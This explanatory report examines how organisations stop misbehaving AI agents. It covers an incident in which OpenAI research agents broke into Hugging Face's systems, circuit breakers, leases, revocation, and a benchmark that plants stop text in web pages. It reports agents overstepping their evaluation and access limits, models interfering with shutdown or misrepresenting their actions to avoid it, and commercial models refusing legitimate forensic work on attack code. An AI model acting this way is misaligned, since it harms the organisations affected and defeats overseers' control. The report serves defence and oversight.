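| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity makes an internal service unavailable. OpenAI finds signs of an administrator-level break-in, takes the service offline and revokes the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity evaluations |
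| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, and Hugging Face's staff cut them off |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | Another alert warns OpenAI of unusual activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the intrusion, informs Hugging Face and begins to contain them |
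| 23 July | OpenAI's staff report that all work involving that family of research models has been shut down |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds one more version from the same family and shuts it down |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, with the help of AI. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that language models sorted through the company's security data and that the connection between several signals exposed the attack. But MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* reports that the system did not mark the alert as critical, so it did not page the on-call team at once. The agent spent about two and a half days inside the network, over a weekend. Hugging Face said it lost valuable response time because of the mistake, and it has since changed its alerts so that a serious one pages somebody within minutes on any day.

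Hugging Face also stopped the intrusion, by shutting down the service that the agents had exploited and cutting off their access to its internal systems. As Perez points out, it did so without knowing where the attack came from. Its staff did need to know which access to remove.

Tracing the attack took longer. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July, seven days after it ended. Perez puts the gap at four days, which fits a count from Hugging Face's public disclosure. An alert about different activity, inside OpenAI's own systems, had led it to the agents. OpenAI made the connection when it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials.

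Speed alone does not explain these delays. The 17,600 actions over four and a half days averaged fewer than three a minute, which a person could have followed if they had come from one agent in one place. But they came from many short-lived environments, and most led nowhere. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face as saying that the successful path was "hidden inside the noise" of thousands of failed ones. It adds that even a kill switch would be of no use to people who can't see that they need it.

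A team's knowledge of a problem shortens the gap only when it reaches someone who will act on it. OpenAI's longest delay came from its staff's decision on 27 June not to end an evaluation run. They had an alert, knew which evaluation had caused it and could have ended the run, but judged this unnecessary. The first measures against the intrusion came 23 days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as one of several missed warnings. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It also says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand, in early July, how significant the agents' messages to each other were.

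A stop on 27 June might not have prevented the intrusion. OpenAI intervened on 5 July, but the agents found another way out after it resumed its evaluations two days later.

Once OpenAI had decided to act, activation was quick. In the first hours of 20 July, its staff removed 22 administrator accounts and ended six processes that the agents had created. Reaching every copy of the models took until 29 July.

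After the attack, Hugging Face also used language models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which it says took hours instead of days. It lost some time because the first commercial models it tried, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, refused to examine attack code. It then used GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can run on their own computers. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test such a model before they need it. A company that may have to understand thousands of an agent's actions before restarting it has good reason to follow that advice.

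### Automatic triggers

A circuit breaker shortens the gap by taking people out of detection and decision. Its threshold determines whether it does any good.

Microsoft's toolkit, whose default rate limits the invoice company uses, includes a detector that gives each agent an anomaly score:

*anomaly score = (actual call rate ÷ baseline rate) × privilege multiplier*

The actual rate is the number of calls in a recent period (60 seconds in the tutorial) divided by the length of that period. The baseline is the rate the company expects.

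The multiplier reflects how far a call exceeds the agent's privileges. The toolkit sorts agents and the functions they call into four privilege levels, from ring 0 (the highest) to ring 3 (the sandbox). If an agent in ring 3 calls a function in ring 0, the multiplier is 3. It is never less than 1, so a call at the agent's own level leaves the score unchanged.

| Score | Severity | Does the breaker trip? |
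|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | None | No |
| 2 to below 5 | Low | No |
| 5 to below 10 | Medium | No |
| 10 to below 20 | High | Yes |
| 20 or more | Critical | Yes |

Once the breaker trips, the agent stays blocked until an operator resets it.

The tutorial's example of a full set of controls uses a baseline of 10 calls a second. The invoice agent is a standard agent in ring 2. Suppose its payment tool is in the same ring. At its permitted 20 calls a second, the agent scores 20 ÷ 10 × 1 = 2. The initial burst raises the first minute's score to about 2.07. The detector records a low-severity anomaly, and the payments continue.

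To score 10, the agent would have to make 100 calls a second, five times what the rate limit allows. The limiter comes before the detector in this example, so the calls it refuses don't count towards the score. Even if the agent called functions in ring 0, its score would reach only about 4. A sandboxed agent, limited to 5 calls a second, would score about 1.5 for the same behaviour. With these settings, neither kind of agent can trip the breaker, however long it misbehaves. A company can change these example settings, but if it copied them, its breaker would do nothing against this fraud.

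In the example, the software also kills an agent once the limiter has refused it more than ten times. If the deceived agent attempts 30 payments a second, it empties the bucket in four seconds and reaches its eleventh refusal about a second later, after roughly 142 payments and a loss of about $140,600. An agent that attempts exactly 20 payments a second is never refused and can continue all night.

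A better baseline would come from the agent's own history. Suppose the invoice agent normally makes two payments a minute and no other calls. A score of 10 then means 20 payments in a minute, and the breaker trips after a loss of $19,800. This works well against a fast fraud. A fraud at six payments a minute scores only 3 and continues, although people have more time to notice it.

A breaker based on the money sent to one account, such as the $5,000 cap, would trip at either pace.

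### The price of false alarms

A lower threshold makes the breaker stop an agent that has done nothing wrong more often. At the end of the month, the finance staff may forward 30 genuine invoices at once. If the agent pays them within a minute, it scores 15 on the new baseline and the breaker trips. The company could raise the threshold to 20, but a fraudster could then take $39,600 before the breaker trips, twice as much as before.

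Triggers based on refused calls have the same problem. The tutorial's example sets no time limit for the ten refusals, so an agent that runs for weeks could get a few on each busy day, eventually reach ten, and be killed for ordinary work.

Real attacks are rare, so even an accurate trigger may produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the breaker checks the agent once a minute, or 43,200 times in a 30-day month, and is wrong once in a thousand checks. It would cause about 43 false stops a month. If a real attack comes once in ten years, the company would have about 5,200 false stops for each attack.

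Whether an automatic breaker is worth its false stops depends on how fast the agent can do harm. At the full rate limit, a two-second automatic response saves $5,900,400 compared with a five-minute human one. Spread over 5,184 false stops, that is about $1,138 each, so the breaker is worthwhile if a false stop costs less than that. At six payments a minute, the automatic response saves at most $29,700, or less than $6 per false stop. Having a clerk spend half an hour investigating each alarm would cost the company far more. For a slow agent, the company would do better with a trigger that calls a person, as long as someone answers at night.

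These figures apply when a person would otherwise respond within five minutes. If nobody noticed until morning, even the slow agent could lose more than $2 million, and the automatic stop would be worth about $412 for each false alarm.

A stop is less disruptive if it is easy to reverse. The breaker could pause the invoice agent with its work intact and page a manager, who would only need to check the list of payments and release the agent. The pause should last until she answers.

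Choosing which alerts should wake somebody matters as much as the detector. Frequent false alarms make people less attentive, as frequent approval requests do. But a company that lowers the priority of too many alerts to avoid this may repeat Hugging Face's mistake, in which the software detected the attack but nobody was called.

Triggers that examine what an agent is doing may avoid some of this trade-off. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI ran the automatic reviewer from its commercial products on a set of the agents' recorded runs, and reports that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. This suggests that existing tools could have detected the attack at the time. However, the reviewer's usefulness as a trigger also depends on how often it flags harmless runs, which a test on runs from a known attack can't measure.

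### Moving the human decision earlier

If people are too slow to decide during an incident, they can decide beforehand. Ghanem proposes an "action envelope", a set of actions that an accountable person authorises in advance, with limits on their use. The organisation must be able to reverse every action in the envelope soon enough to tolerate a mistake. The agent carries out those actions at full speed, and people inspect a sample afterwards. Any other action waits for approval, and if it can't wait, the agent may not take it.

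Ghanem uses five criteria to decide how much freedom an agent should have:

- how severe the harm would be if the action were wrong
- whether, and how quickly, somebody could undo it
- how the time available for a decision compares with the time a competent person needs to review it
- whether an independent check exists, preferably one that does not use a learned model
- whether an adversary can influence the information behind the action

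He considers the ability to undo an action the most important of these, because "reversibility converts an error into a cost." His example of a suitable action is a self-expiring block on a suspicious source of network traffic. A mistaken block would inconvenience a genuine customer for a while, but if the software waited for a person, an attack might be over before anyone answered.

The invoice agent can request a payment in a fraction of a second, but the supplier may not expect the money for weeks. A clerk who needs two minutes to check the payment therefore has plenty of time. The company loses that time only because it lets the agent's request become a final transfer immediately.

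It could therefore divide the work. Reading invoices, matching them to purchase orders and preparing payments are all reversible, so the agent can do them at any speed. The payments then wait in a queue for a fixed period, during which anyone in the finance department can cancel them. If the total reaction time is T and the holding period is H, the estimate becomes:

*payments beyond recall = 0 if T is less than H; otherwise at most burst + rate × (T − H)*

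If payments are held for 24 hours, a fraud that starts at 2 a.m. and is discovered at 8 a.m. costs the company nothing, as long as stopping the agent also cancels the queued payments. If the fraud starts at 2 a.m. on Saturday and nobody discovers it until 8 a.m. on Monday, it has run for 54 hours, and the payments queued in the first 30 hours have already gone out. The company should count only working hours towards the hold, because attackers can choose to start at a weekend.

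The agent must not be able to shorten the hold or release the queue. Ghanem lets only people change an envelope, whatever the agent's level of freedom. Undoing an action must also work in practice. He would let software isolate a production computer without approval only if the company has a tested, automatic way to restore it.

Inspection afterwards is better at catching repeated harms than single ones. A clerk who checks a random one in 20 of the queued payments has a 95% chance of picking at least one from a series of 60 fraudulent payments, but only a 5% chance of picking a single fraudulent payment. Large payments and payments to new accounts should therefore still wait for individual approval.

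Ghanem predicts that, when agents take many actions, inspecting a sample in this way will catch more errors than asking people to approve every one. His article is conceptual and reports no experiment of its own. The prediction is plausible given what happens to reviewers who face too many requests, but sampling can't protect a company against a rare, irreversible error that the sample misses.

The same approach works for the stop itself. Pausing the invoice agent at two in the morning is easy to reverse, so a manager can authorise software to do it whenever certain conditions arise. Ghanem argues that a simple, independent program can trigger a halt, but that a named person must set its thresholds and answer for the decision to trust it.

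Ghanem also recommends regular drills in which staff halt a system and record how long it takes. They should be able to halt it before the consequences become unacceptable. The invoice company could plant fake payments in a test system one night, without warning the staff on duty, and time all four parts of the gap. If detection takes six hours, the company needs to hold payments for more than six hours, add an automatic trigger, or prevent the agent from making payments at night.

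## How an agent is stopped, and why a stop can be incomplete

A company stops an agent by taking away something it needs to act. The invoice agent needs a running program, valid credentials, a route to its tools, a network connection and a model to choose its next step. Removing any one of these will disrupt the agent but leave something else running.

### Five places to cut

| Cut-off point | What stops | How fast | What can continue |
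|---|---|---|---|
| Process | The loop that consults the model and carries out its tool calls | Usually within seconds on one machine | Payments the bank already has, sub-agents on other machines, new runs |
| Credentials | Access to systems that check whether a credential is still valid | At the next check, which may be an hour away | The program, and anything it can do with other credentials |
| Tool gateway | Every tool call that passes through the gateway | At the next call | Calls by another route |
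| Network | Contact with the bank and other outside systems | Within seconds for new connections | Work on local files or with a local model |
| Model access | The choice of any further step | At the next request to the model | Tool calls left over from the last reply |

These timings are typical and vary with the set-up.

Ending the process is the most direct way to stop an agent, and it worked in the OpenClaw incident, but the agent may start again. Companies often run important programs under supervising software that restarts them after a crash, and this software may restart an agent that was killed deliberately. The next invoice to arrive by email could also start a new run. The operator therefore has to end the current run and block new ones.

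Cutting off the model doesn't cancel the tool calls in its last reply. If that reply requested 40 payments, the company's software may send all 40, worth $39,600 in total, before it calls the model again. The software can avoid this by checking for a stop order before every tool call.

A network block can leave a similar gap because some firewalls apply a new rule only to new connections. An agent with an open connection to the bank could keep using it until somebody closes it.

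Each way of stopping an agent can miss something, so the company should use several. For the invoice agent, the manager should first stop payments at the payment gateway, because the money leaves through it. She can then revoke the bank credentials, block the network and end the process. Ending the process comes last because a program that can't reach anything does little harm, and its memory may hold evidence of what went wrong. If she doesn't know how the agent is making its payments, she should end the process at once and accept the loss of evidence.

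### Why revoked access can keep working

When a company revokes a credential, the revocation has to reach the system that accepts it. Many access tokens carry an expiry time and the issuer's digital signature. A server, such as a bank's, can check both without contacting the issuer, which is fast and works even when the issuer is offline. But this check doesn't show whether the issuer has revoked the token, so the server accepts a revoked token until it expires.

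Suppose the invoice agent's token lasts an hour and the manager revokes it ten minutes after the agent received it. At six payments a minute, the agent could still make 300 payments in the remaining 50 minutes and lose $297,000. The bank could check every request with the issuer, but this slows payments down and makes them depend on the issuer. It could also keep a list of revoked tokens, but a revoked token would still work until the bank received the updated list.

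Software can also keep relying on an old permission. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber security agencies in five countries, describes an agent that handles customer support requests. The organisation grants the agent broad access at start-up, and the software relies on that decision instead of checking each request. An attacker who takes over a scheduling component connected to the agent can then use the old permission to reach sensitive account functions. The agencies recommend that a central service check the agent's identity and permissions at every request.

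Another solution is to keep the credential away from the agent. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) suggests using a proxy, a program that adds the credential to a request after it leaves the agent. The invoice agent would then have no bank token to keep using, and shutting off the proxy would stop its payments at the next request. The proxy would still hold a valid token, so the company would have to protect it carefully.

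### Permission that runs out by itself

All these cuts work only if a command reaches the right place. If a network fault separated the manager from the agent's machine, pressing the button would do nothing, and the agent might still be able to reach the bank.

A lease solves this problem. It is a permission that expires after a short, fixed time unless a control server renews it. To stop the agent, the manager records a stop order on the control server, which then refuses the next renewal. The agent loses its permission even if the order never reaches it. It also loses its permission if the control server breaks down.

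*longest delay after a stop order = the shorter of the command's travel time and the time left on the lease*

If the command never arrives, the loss depends on the length of the lease. The table is for an agent that makes six payments a minute and has just renewed its lease when the manager records the order.

| Length of lease | Payments after the order | Loss | Renewals in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
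| 1 hour | 360 | $356,400 | 24 |
| 5 minutes | 30 | $29,700 | 288 |
| 1 minute | 6 | $5,940 | 1,440 |

A short lease makes the agent depend more on the control server. If the server is down for ten minutes, an agent with a five-minute lease will stop even though nothing is wrong with it, while an agent with a one-hour lease will probably carry on. Suppliers rarely mind waiting ten minutes for their money, so the invoice company can use a short lease.

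The lease works only if the agent can't extend it. The bank or payment gateway must enforce the expiry by its own clock, because a program on the agent's machine could ignore the deadline or turn the clock back. The control server must also check for a stop order before each renewal. Renewing every lease automatically would defeat the lease, just as the clerk's script defeats a dead man's switch.

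A company can build a lease from ordinary short-lived tokens, as long as the issuer checks for a stop order before replacing each token. The NCSC advises giving credentials the shortest practical lifetime, and the Australian Signals Directorate recommends credentials that expire when the job is complete.

### Okta, CrowdStrike and the NCSC

Okta's manual kill switch, described earlier, works on credentials and leaves existing tokens valid. According to Okta, policy violations and unusual behaviour will not trigger it. Customers who want a near-real-time response must set up their own monitoring alerts and keep a runbook, a written procedure for the person who answers them. Okta plans to add automatic triggers.

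An invoice company that used Okta should add steps to that runbook to revoke the existing tokens and to check what other software gets its tokens from the authorisation server, since that software could lose access too.

The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents* reports that CrowdStrike launched its product on 3 November 2026. The software ends an agent, blocks its relaunch and cuts off its network access. CrowdStrike says the software also logs each action.

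At launch, CrowdStrike's product can stop a running agent only at a gateway, a central point where software inspects the prompts agents send to models and the models' replies. CrowdStrike has yet to add a stop on the device where the agent runs. This gap is important by the company's own reasoning, since it criticises network-only tools on the grounds that agents run on devices, not on the network, and that such tools can't see an agent whose model runs locally.

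A stop at the gateway appears to have the same weaknesses. If the invoice agent used a model running on a clerk's laptop, its prompts might never pass through the gateway. Removing its network access would still prevent it from reaching the bank, but it could keep changing files on the laptop.

CrowdStrike's two announcements also differ on how far the block on relaunching extends. One says it covers the whole organisation, and the other says it covers a chosen machine or group of machines. A buyer should find out which is correct, because a copy of the agent may be running elsewhere.

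Competitors cut agents off in other ways. According to TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents*, Straiker's product can suspend an agent, revoke its access to tools and data, or take it offline completely. Trust3 AI's product can act automatically when an agent's security score falls below a set level.

The NCSC's advice covers more of the cut-off points than Okta's procedure or CrowdStrike's current product. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the agency published the advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions, and intends to replace it with formal guidance. The NCSC says that organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" immediately. Turner reports that, besides ending the AI process, organisations may need controls that quickly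 restrict network access and interrupt communication between the agent and its model.

The NCSC also ranks network restrictions on four levels. At the strictest level, the agent has no outside network access and uses a model that the organisation runs itself. Such an agent can reach very little, but blocking the internet won't cut it off from its model, so the organisation also needs a way to switch off the model.

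None of these measures recalls a payment that the bank has already received.

### Stops that an agent can refuse

Cutting off an agent's credentials or network connection works whether or not the model follows an instruction to stop. A website owner can't end the process of somebody else's agent or cut off its model. The owner can refuse the agent's requests, but only after recognising them. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* tests whether the owner can stop a malicious agent by placing text in a web page that the agent reads.

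The paper's benchmark, KILLBENCH, contains 550 harmful requests in eight categories, such as collecting personal data and scanning a website for weaknesses. The researchers worded the requests to get past the models' refusals. They built agents on four ordinary models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, xAI's Grok-4.3, Google's Gemma4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6. They ran each model as a text-only agent, as an agent that also processed images, and as an agent told beforehand to ignore stop signals in web pages. They also used a fifth model, an "uncensored" version of Qwen without its safety training.

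Every agent that had not already refused met the stopping text on the second page it visited. The researchers counted a success only if the agent halted at once, before doing anything harmful. Some agents refused the task before they reached the text, so the main measure corrects for this:

*adjusted halt rate = share of all runs that halt at the text ÷ (1 − share that stop before reaching it)*

If 20% of runs stop early and 40% halt at the text, for instance, the adjusted rate is 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 50%.

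The researchers compared four kinds of text. They also gave 250 harmless tasks to GPT-5.2 to test whether the same texts would disrupt legitimate agents.

| Text in the page | Adjusted halt rate, average of all agents | Harmful runs halted, GPT-5.2 (unadjusted) | Harmless tasks completed, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | Not applicable | 78.66% |
| A command to stop | 46.3% | 52.90% | 0.80% |
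| A legal warning | 22.6% | 31.88% | 1.60% |
| Characters optimised on a different model | 3.7% | 6.12% | 48.39% |
| Text found by an automated search | 47.1% | 49.96% | 22.00% |

The most effective texts stopped fewer than half the agents on average, and results varied widely between models. Averaged over the four texts, the adjusted halt rate was 46.2% for GPT-5.2, 25.7% for Qwen3.6, 19.0% for the uncensored model and 8.9% for Gemma4. The highest rate was 98.11%, for a Grok-4.3 agent that processed images and encountered the text from the automated search. The same text halted the text-only Grok-4.3 agent in 71.27% of all runs, but in only 31.07% of runs where the agent had instructions to ignore stop signals, which an attacker can write in a minute.

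The texts also stopped agents doing harmless tasks. GPT-5.2 completed almost none of these tasks after reading the command or the legal warning. The text from the automated search interfered less, probably because the search favoured wording that led a model to decide for itself that its task was illegitimate, but GPT-5.2 still completed only 22% of its harmless tasks. The researchers suggest that website owners limit this interference by placing the text only on sensitive pages, such as those that handle payments.

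These texts would probably stop fewer agents on real websites. An agent might never visit the page with the text, or its software might drop the text before the model reads it. The researchers ran each combination only once and measured whether agents halted, not whether they had caused harm.

The results give a company that runs its own agent a reason not to rely on a message asking it to stop. Even in the best result, about two agents in a hundred kept running. When a bank rejects a revoked credential, the payment fails whatever the model concludes. Some models have interfered with shutdown in tests, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down. The manager should therefore confirm the stop from the bank's records rather than the agent's own report.

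A stop message can still be useful if a forced shutdown follows it. The company might give the agent ten seconds to save its notes, then end the process whether or not the agent has finished saving them.

### Cut at once, finish first or hold

Machinery engineers have long had to choose between a sudden stop and an orderly one. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop according to what happens to the machine's power.

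| Category | On a machine | On the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power goes off immediately | Software revokes the agent's access and ends its process, whatever it is doing |
| 1 | The machine comes to a controlled halt, then the power goes off | Software blocks new payments, records the one under way and then cuts the agent off |
| 2 | The machine comes to a controlled halt and the power stays on | The agent takes no further steps but keeps its memory and its place in the task |

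An immediate cut suits an agent that is doing serious harm or whose behavior nobody understands. Its main drawback is that it can leave records inconsistent, such as when the agent has paid an invoice but not marked it as paid.

A category 1 stop avoids that problem, but the company has to define "finish" narrowly, because a deceived agent that finishes its task will pay the fraudster. Ordinary software should complete only the record of the current payment and accept no new payments, since the model may still be following the forged instruction. The stop also needs a time limit, because a bank that doesn't answer could otherwise keep the agent running indefinitely.

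A category 2 stop suits a manager who needs a few minutes to phone a supplier. The standard does not allow it for emergency stops, which must be category 0 or 1, because a machine that still has power can move again if its controls fail. Similarly, a paused agent still has its credentials, so a software fault or a careless click could restart it. If the manager finds evidence of fraud during the pause, she should cut off the agent's access immediately.

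The company can use different categories at different cut-off points. It might block payments at once, give the accounting software ten seconds to complete its records, and keep the agent's process paused until an investigator has copied its memory.

### What remains after the halt

A stop may cut off an agent after it has sent a payment request but before the bank has answered. The company then can't tell from its own records whether the payment went through. If a clerk assumes it failed and sends it again, the supplier may be paid twice. If each payment has a unique reference number, the clerk can ask the bank what happened to it, and the bank can recognise a repeated request.

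Stopping an agent can leave a transaction half finished. Suppose the agent has entered a supplier's new bank account in the payment system but is stopped before entering it in the accounting system. A clerk may then find two different accounts for the same supplier, and finance staff have to compare the systems before either can safely make payments.

The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may start sub-agents or pass work along a chain that operators can't always see. It recommends that every delegation have an expiry time and that the organisation record who granted it. A sub-agent's delegation then ends at the expiry time unless someone renews it, and operators can use the record to find the agents they need to stop.

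Jobs that an agent has scheduled in other systems can keep running after the agent is stopped. If the agent had followed an instruction in the forged invoice to set up a weekly $990 transfer, the bank would continue to send the money every Friday. A search of the agent's own servers would not find the transfer order, because it is in the bank's system. Staff have to check every system where the agent could have scheduled something.

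A stop can miss copies of an agent, because the same agent may run on several machines and a test version may still have working credentials. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends keeping a register of authorised agents, regularly comparing it with the agents that are running, and refusing access to any agent not on it. Such a register might have helped OpenAI, which found and shut down one last version of its research models nine days after starting to contain them.

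Altered data, such as a changed account number for a genuine supplier, can also outlast the agent.

### Undoing what the agent did

A stop prevents further harm, and compensation tries to repair harm already done. Programmers often arrange a long task as a saga, a series of separate steps in which each step has a second action that undoes it. If *Tᵢ* is a step and *Cᵢ* the action that compensates for it, a task that stops after *k* steps runs as follows:

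*T₁, T₂, …, Tₖ, then Cₖ, …, C₂, C₁*

The software undoes steps in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. For example, it would cancel a payment to a new supplier before deleting the supplier's record.

The kill switch in Microsoft's toolkit includes compensation, which means rolling back unfinished steps. The software that orders the kill can supply a list of the steps in progress. In Microsoft's example, an agent deploying new software is proposing a code change, running tests and releasing the result to a trial system. The kill switch marks all three steps "compensated". The public preview always does this, even if a company has registered a substitute agent, because only the enterprise edition can hand the unfinished work over to a substitute.

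This leaves at least two gaps. A step missing from the list gets no compensation, and a sub-agent's work could easily be left off. The steps in the example also contain only identifying codes, not instructions for undoing them. A company should check whether work described as "compensated" was actually undone.

A code change is easy to reverse because the company controls the system that holds it. After a payment clears, though, the money is in somebody else's account. The company can ask for it back, but the toolkit can't make the recipient return it. If the manager stops the agent after 60 fraudulent payments of $990 have cleared, the stop doesn't recover the $59,400 already sent.

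| State of the payments | Number | Value | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the company's own queue | 20 | $19,800 | Cancel them |
| At the bank, not yet final | 3 | $2,970 | Ask the bank to stop them |
| Cleared | 37 | $36,630 | Ask the banks to help recover the money, and call the police |

In this invented case, the company can be sure of saving only a third of the money. A longer holding period would put more payments in the first row.

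Compensation can also cause new mistakes. If some of the 60 payments were genuine, cancelling the whole queue would leave real suppliers unpaid. Once the agent has stopped, a few minutes' delay does little harm, so a clerk should check which payments are genuine before cancelling any.

The clean-up also needs credentials. If the manager revokes the only credential that can reach the bank, the company's software can't cancel anything there. The company should keep a separate clean-up credential that can cancel payments but not make them, and store it where the agent can't read it.

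### Testing the stop before an emergency

A written procedure may contain steps that no longer work, and staff may discover this only during a drill. The Australian Signals Directorate tells organisations to develop and test procedures for detecting a compromised agent, containing it and recovering from it. At the invoice company, a test of the stop itself could run as follows:

1. Connect a copy of the agent to a fake bank and have it send a steady stream of small payments.
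2. Order the stop and note the time.
3. Find the last payment that the fake bank accepted. The interval between the order and that payment shows how long the stop took to work.
4. Look for tokens that still work, sub-agents, scheduled transfers and other copies of the agent.
5. Repeat the test with each cut-off point on its own.
6. Block the stop command and confirm that the agent stops when its lease runs out.

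The fifth step matters because one cut can hide the failure of another. If ending the process stops every payment, nobody will notice that the token was still valid. Testing the cuts separately also helps reveal common-cause failures, which can occur when one password controls several cuts.

A company should repeat the drill whenever it changes the agent's tools or credentials. A new payment service, for instance, may give the agent a route to the bank that the old procedure doesn't block.

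The results can also determine when the agent may run. According to Turner, the NCSC suggests that organisations first run experiments during office hours, when more people are available to watch, and extend them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective.

### Preserving the evidence

After a stop, the company has to find out what the agent did. Parnes, the security executive who objected to kill switches, told Cybernews that a large part of the difficulty is "proving afterward what it did". The company may need that proof to recover money, answer its suppliers and decide whether the agent can run again.

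Ending an agent's process can erase the most useful evidence, because the current conversation, including the forged instruction, may exist only in the process's memory. Cutting off the agent's access first gives an investigator time to copy that memory. If the software saves every message as it arrives, even an immediate stop loses little of the conversation.

The agent must also be unable to change or delete the records. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that agents have no permission to write to logs and that a person review any request to delete them. In its example, an agent has permission to change files across an organisation's devices. A malicious insider asks the agent to install a security update and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. The NCSC advises making logs immutable where possible.

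The agent's transcript is not enough for an investigation, because a deceived agent may record a fraudulent payment as routine. The NCSC also wants organisations to collect access logs, proxy activity and network traffic. For the invoice agent, the most important outside record is the bank's statement. An investigator can match each payment on it to a tool call, and any payment without a matching call suggests the agent had another route to the bank.

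Complete records can be hard to use. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that agents' logs are often huge, repetitive and loosely structured, so a company should make sure before an incident that somebody can search them.

### Starting again

As with an emergency stop on a machine, resetting the kill switch should not restart the agent. A person should restart the agent in a separate step, after the company has dealt with the cause of the stop and whatever the agent left behind.

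For the invoice agent, somebody first has to remove the forged invoice from the inbox and the forged instruction from any saved conversation or notes. The company should also issue new credentials, restore any supplier details the agent changed, and compare its accounts with the bank's records. If a change to the agent's software or instructions contributed to the problem, the company can go back to an earlier version. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends keeping known-good versions for this purpose.

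Removing one invoice doesn't stop the fraudster from sending another. Before the restart, the company needs a control that would have caught the first one, such as approval for payments to new accounts. It can test the control by giving the forged invoice to a copy of the agent connected to the fake bank.

The agent should then return with less freedom than it had before. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends increasing an agent's access and independence in stages, and reducing them after failures. The invoice agent might spend its first week only preparing payments for a clerk to approve. If that goes well, it could make small payments to established suppliers during office hours, and later resume working at night.

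If 300 invoices have piled up and the agent tries to pay them all at once, it will trip the circuit breaker described earlier, which blocks it at 20 payments in a minute. The company can avoid this by releasing the invoices in small batches, such as ten a minute, which would clear the backlog in half an hour.

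## Who may stop an agent, and on what evidence

A working kill switch can go unused because the person on duty lacks permission to press it, or because the people with permission disagree about whether the danger is real. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, argues in *The Law of Stop* that stopping is an institutional practice as well as a technical one. Besides a working switch, a company needs rules about who may use it, on what grounds, and who is responsible for mistakes.

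### Four questions about any stop

Perez analyses every kind of stop with the same four questions. His own terms are in brackets.

- What can people interrupt, how quickly, and at what risk of further harm? (technical affordances)
- Who may order the stop, and against whose objection? (interruption authority)
- What evidence is enough? (epistemic triggers)
- Whose knowledge counts in starting, confirming or contesting a stop? (epistemic standing)

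The invoice company might decide that $5,000 in payments to one new account is enough evidence to stop its agent. It would also have to decide whose reports its staff can act on. If a supplier phones to say that somebody has changed its bank details, the staff need to know whether they can stop the agent based on that call or must first get confirmation from the finance department.

Perez applies the questions to four technologies, which he arranges roughly in order of difficulty.

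| Technology | What people can stop | Who may stop it | What evidence is enough | Whose knowledge counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalator | The whole machine, at once and usually safely | Anyone present | A danger that people can see | Anyone's |
| Process plant | The process, in a set order | Qualified operators, regulators and courts | Readings that cross limits fixed in advance | That of trained operators and officials |
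| Railway | A train, in coordination with the trains around it | Passengers raise an alarm; drivers and controllers act on it | Signals defined in rule books | That of passengers and staff |
| AI agents | Parts of the system, while other parts may keep running | The developer, the organisation that runs the agent and the infrastructure operator, each for its own part | Mostly what the company itself judges to be enough | Divided among developer, operator and user |

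### From the escalator to the agent

Even the simplest stop can fail if nobody uses it. In the Somerville accident described earlier, two riders were willing to help and pulled briefly at the trapped man, but no rider reached for the marked stop button. After he died, the transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders to use it. In July 2026 the same escalator trapped a second person, and somebody used the button within about two minutes. Two accidents can't prove that the campaign worked, but reminding people takes little effort.

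Publicizing an escalator's stop button also carries a risk, because a sudden stop can throw riders off their feet. Washington's transit authority once avoided drawing attention to its buttons for fear of pranksters. It ordered prominent signs only after clothing caught in an escalator strangled a rider.

In a process plant, a sudden stop can cause the explosion or toxic release it was meant to prevent. US federal rules therefore assign emergency shutdown to qualified operators. But the worker who first notices a leak may not be one of them. California changed its refinery rules after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, so that any employee may recommend a shutdown and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one.

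Authority and expertise don't help if people misread the evidence. At a DuPont plant in Texas in 2014, alarms warned control room staff of high pressure, which they attributed to a familiar problem with condensed water. A release of toxic gas then killed four workers.

On modern trains, a passenger who pulls the alarm between stations alerts the driver, who decides where to stop. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers in a smoky carriage pulled the alarm, saw no response and could not open the doors. About 13 of them climbed down onto the track. The alarm had worked as designed, but nobody had told the passengers this. A clerk who reports a suspicious payment also needs a prompt answer, or she may try to fix the problem herself.

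Agents present all of these difficulties, and a capable agent may also try to prevent a stop. Perez also describes the opposite failure, in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. A company must therefore verify who is ordering a stop, or an attacker could use the kill switch against the company.

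### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez tested his theory on about 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm. Two language models from different companies coded each incident independently, using a protocol he had fixed in advance. He kept 1,213 incidents for analysis and found no stop in about 970 of them, or roughly 80%.

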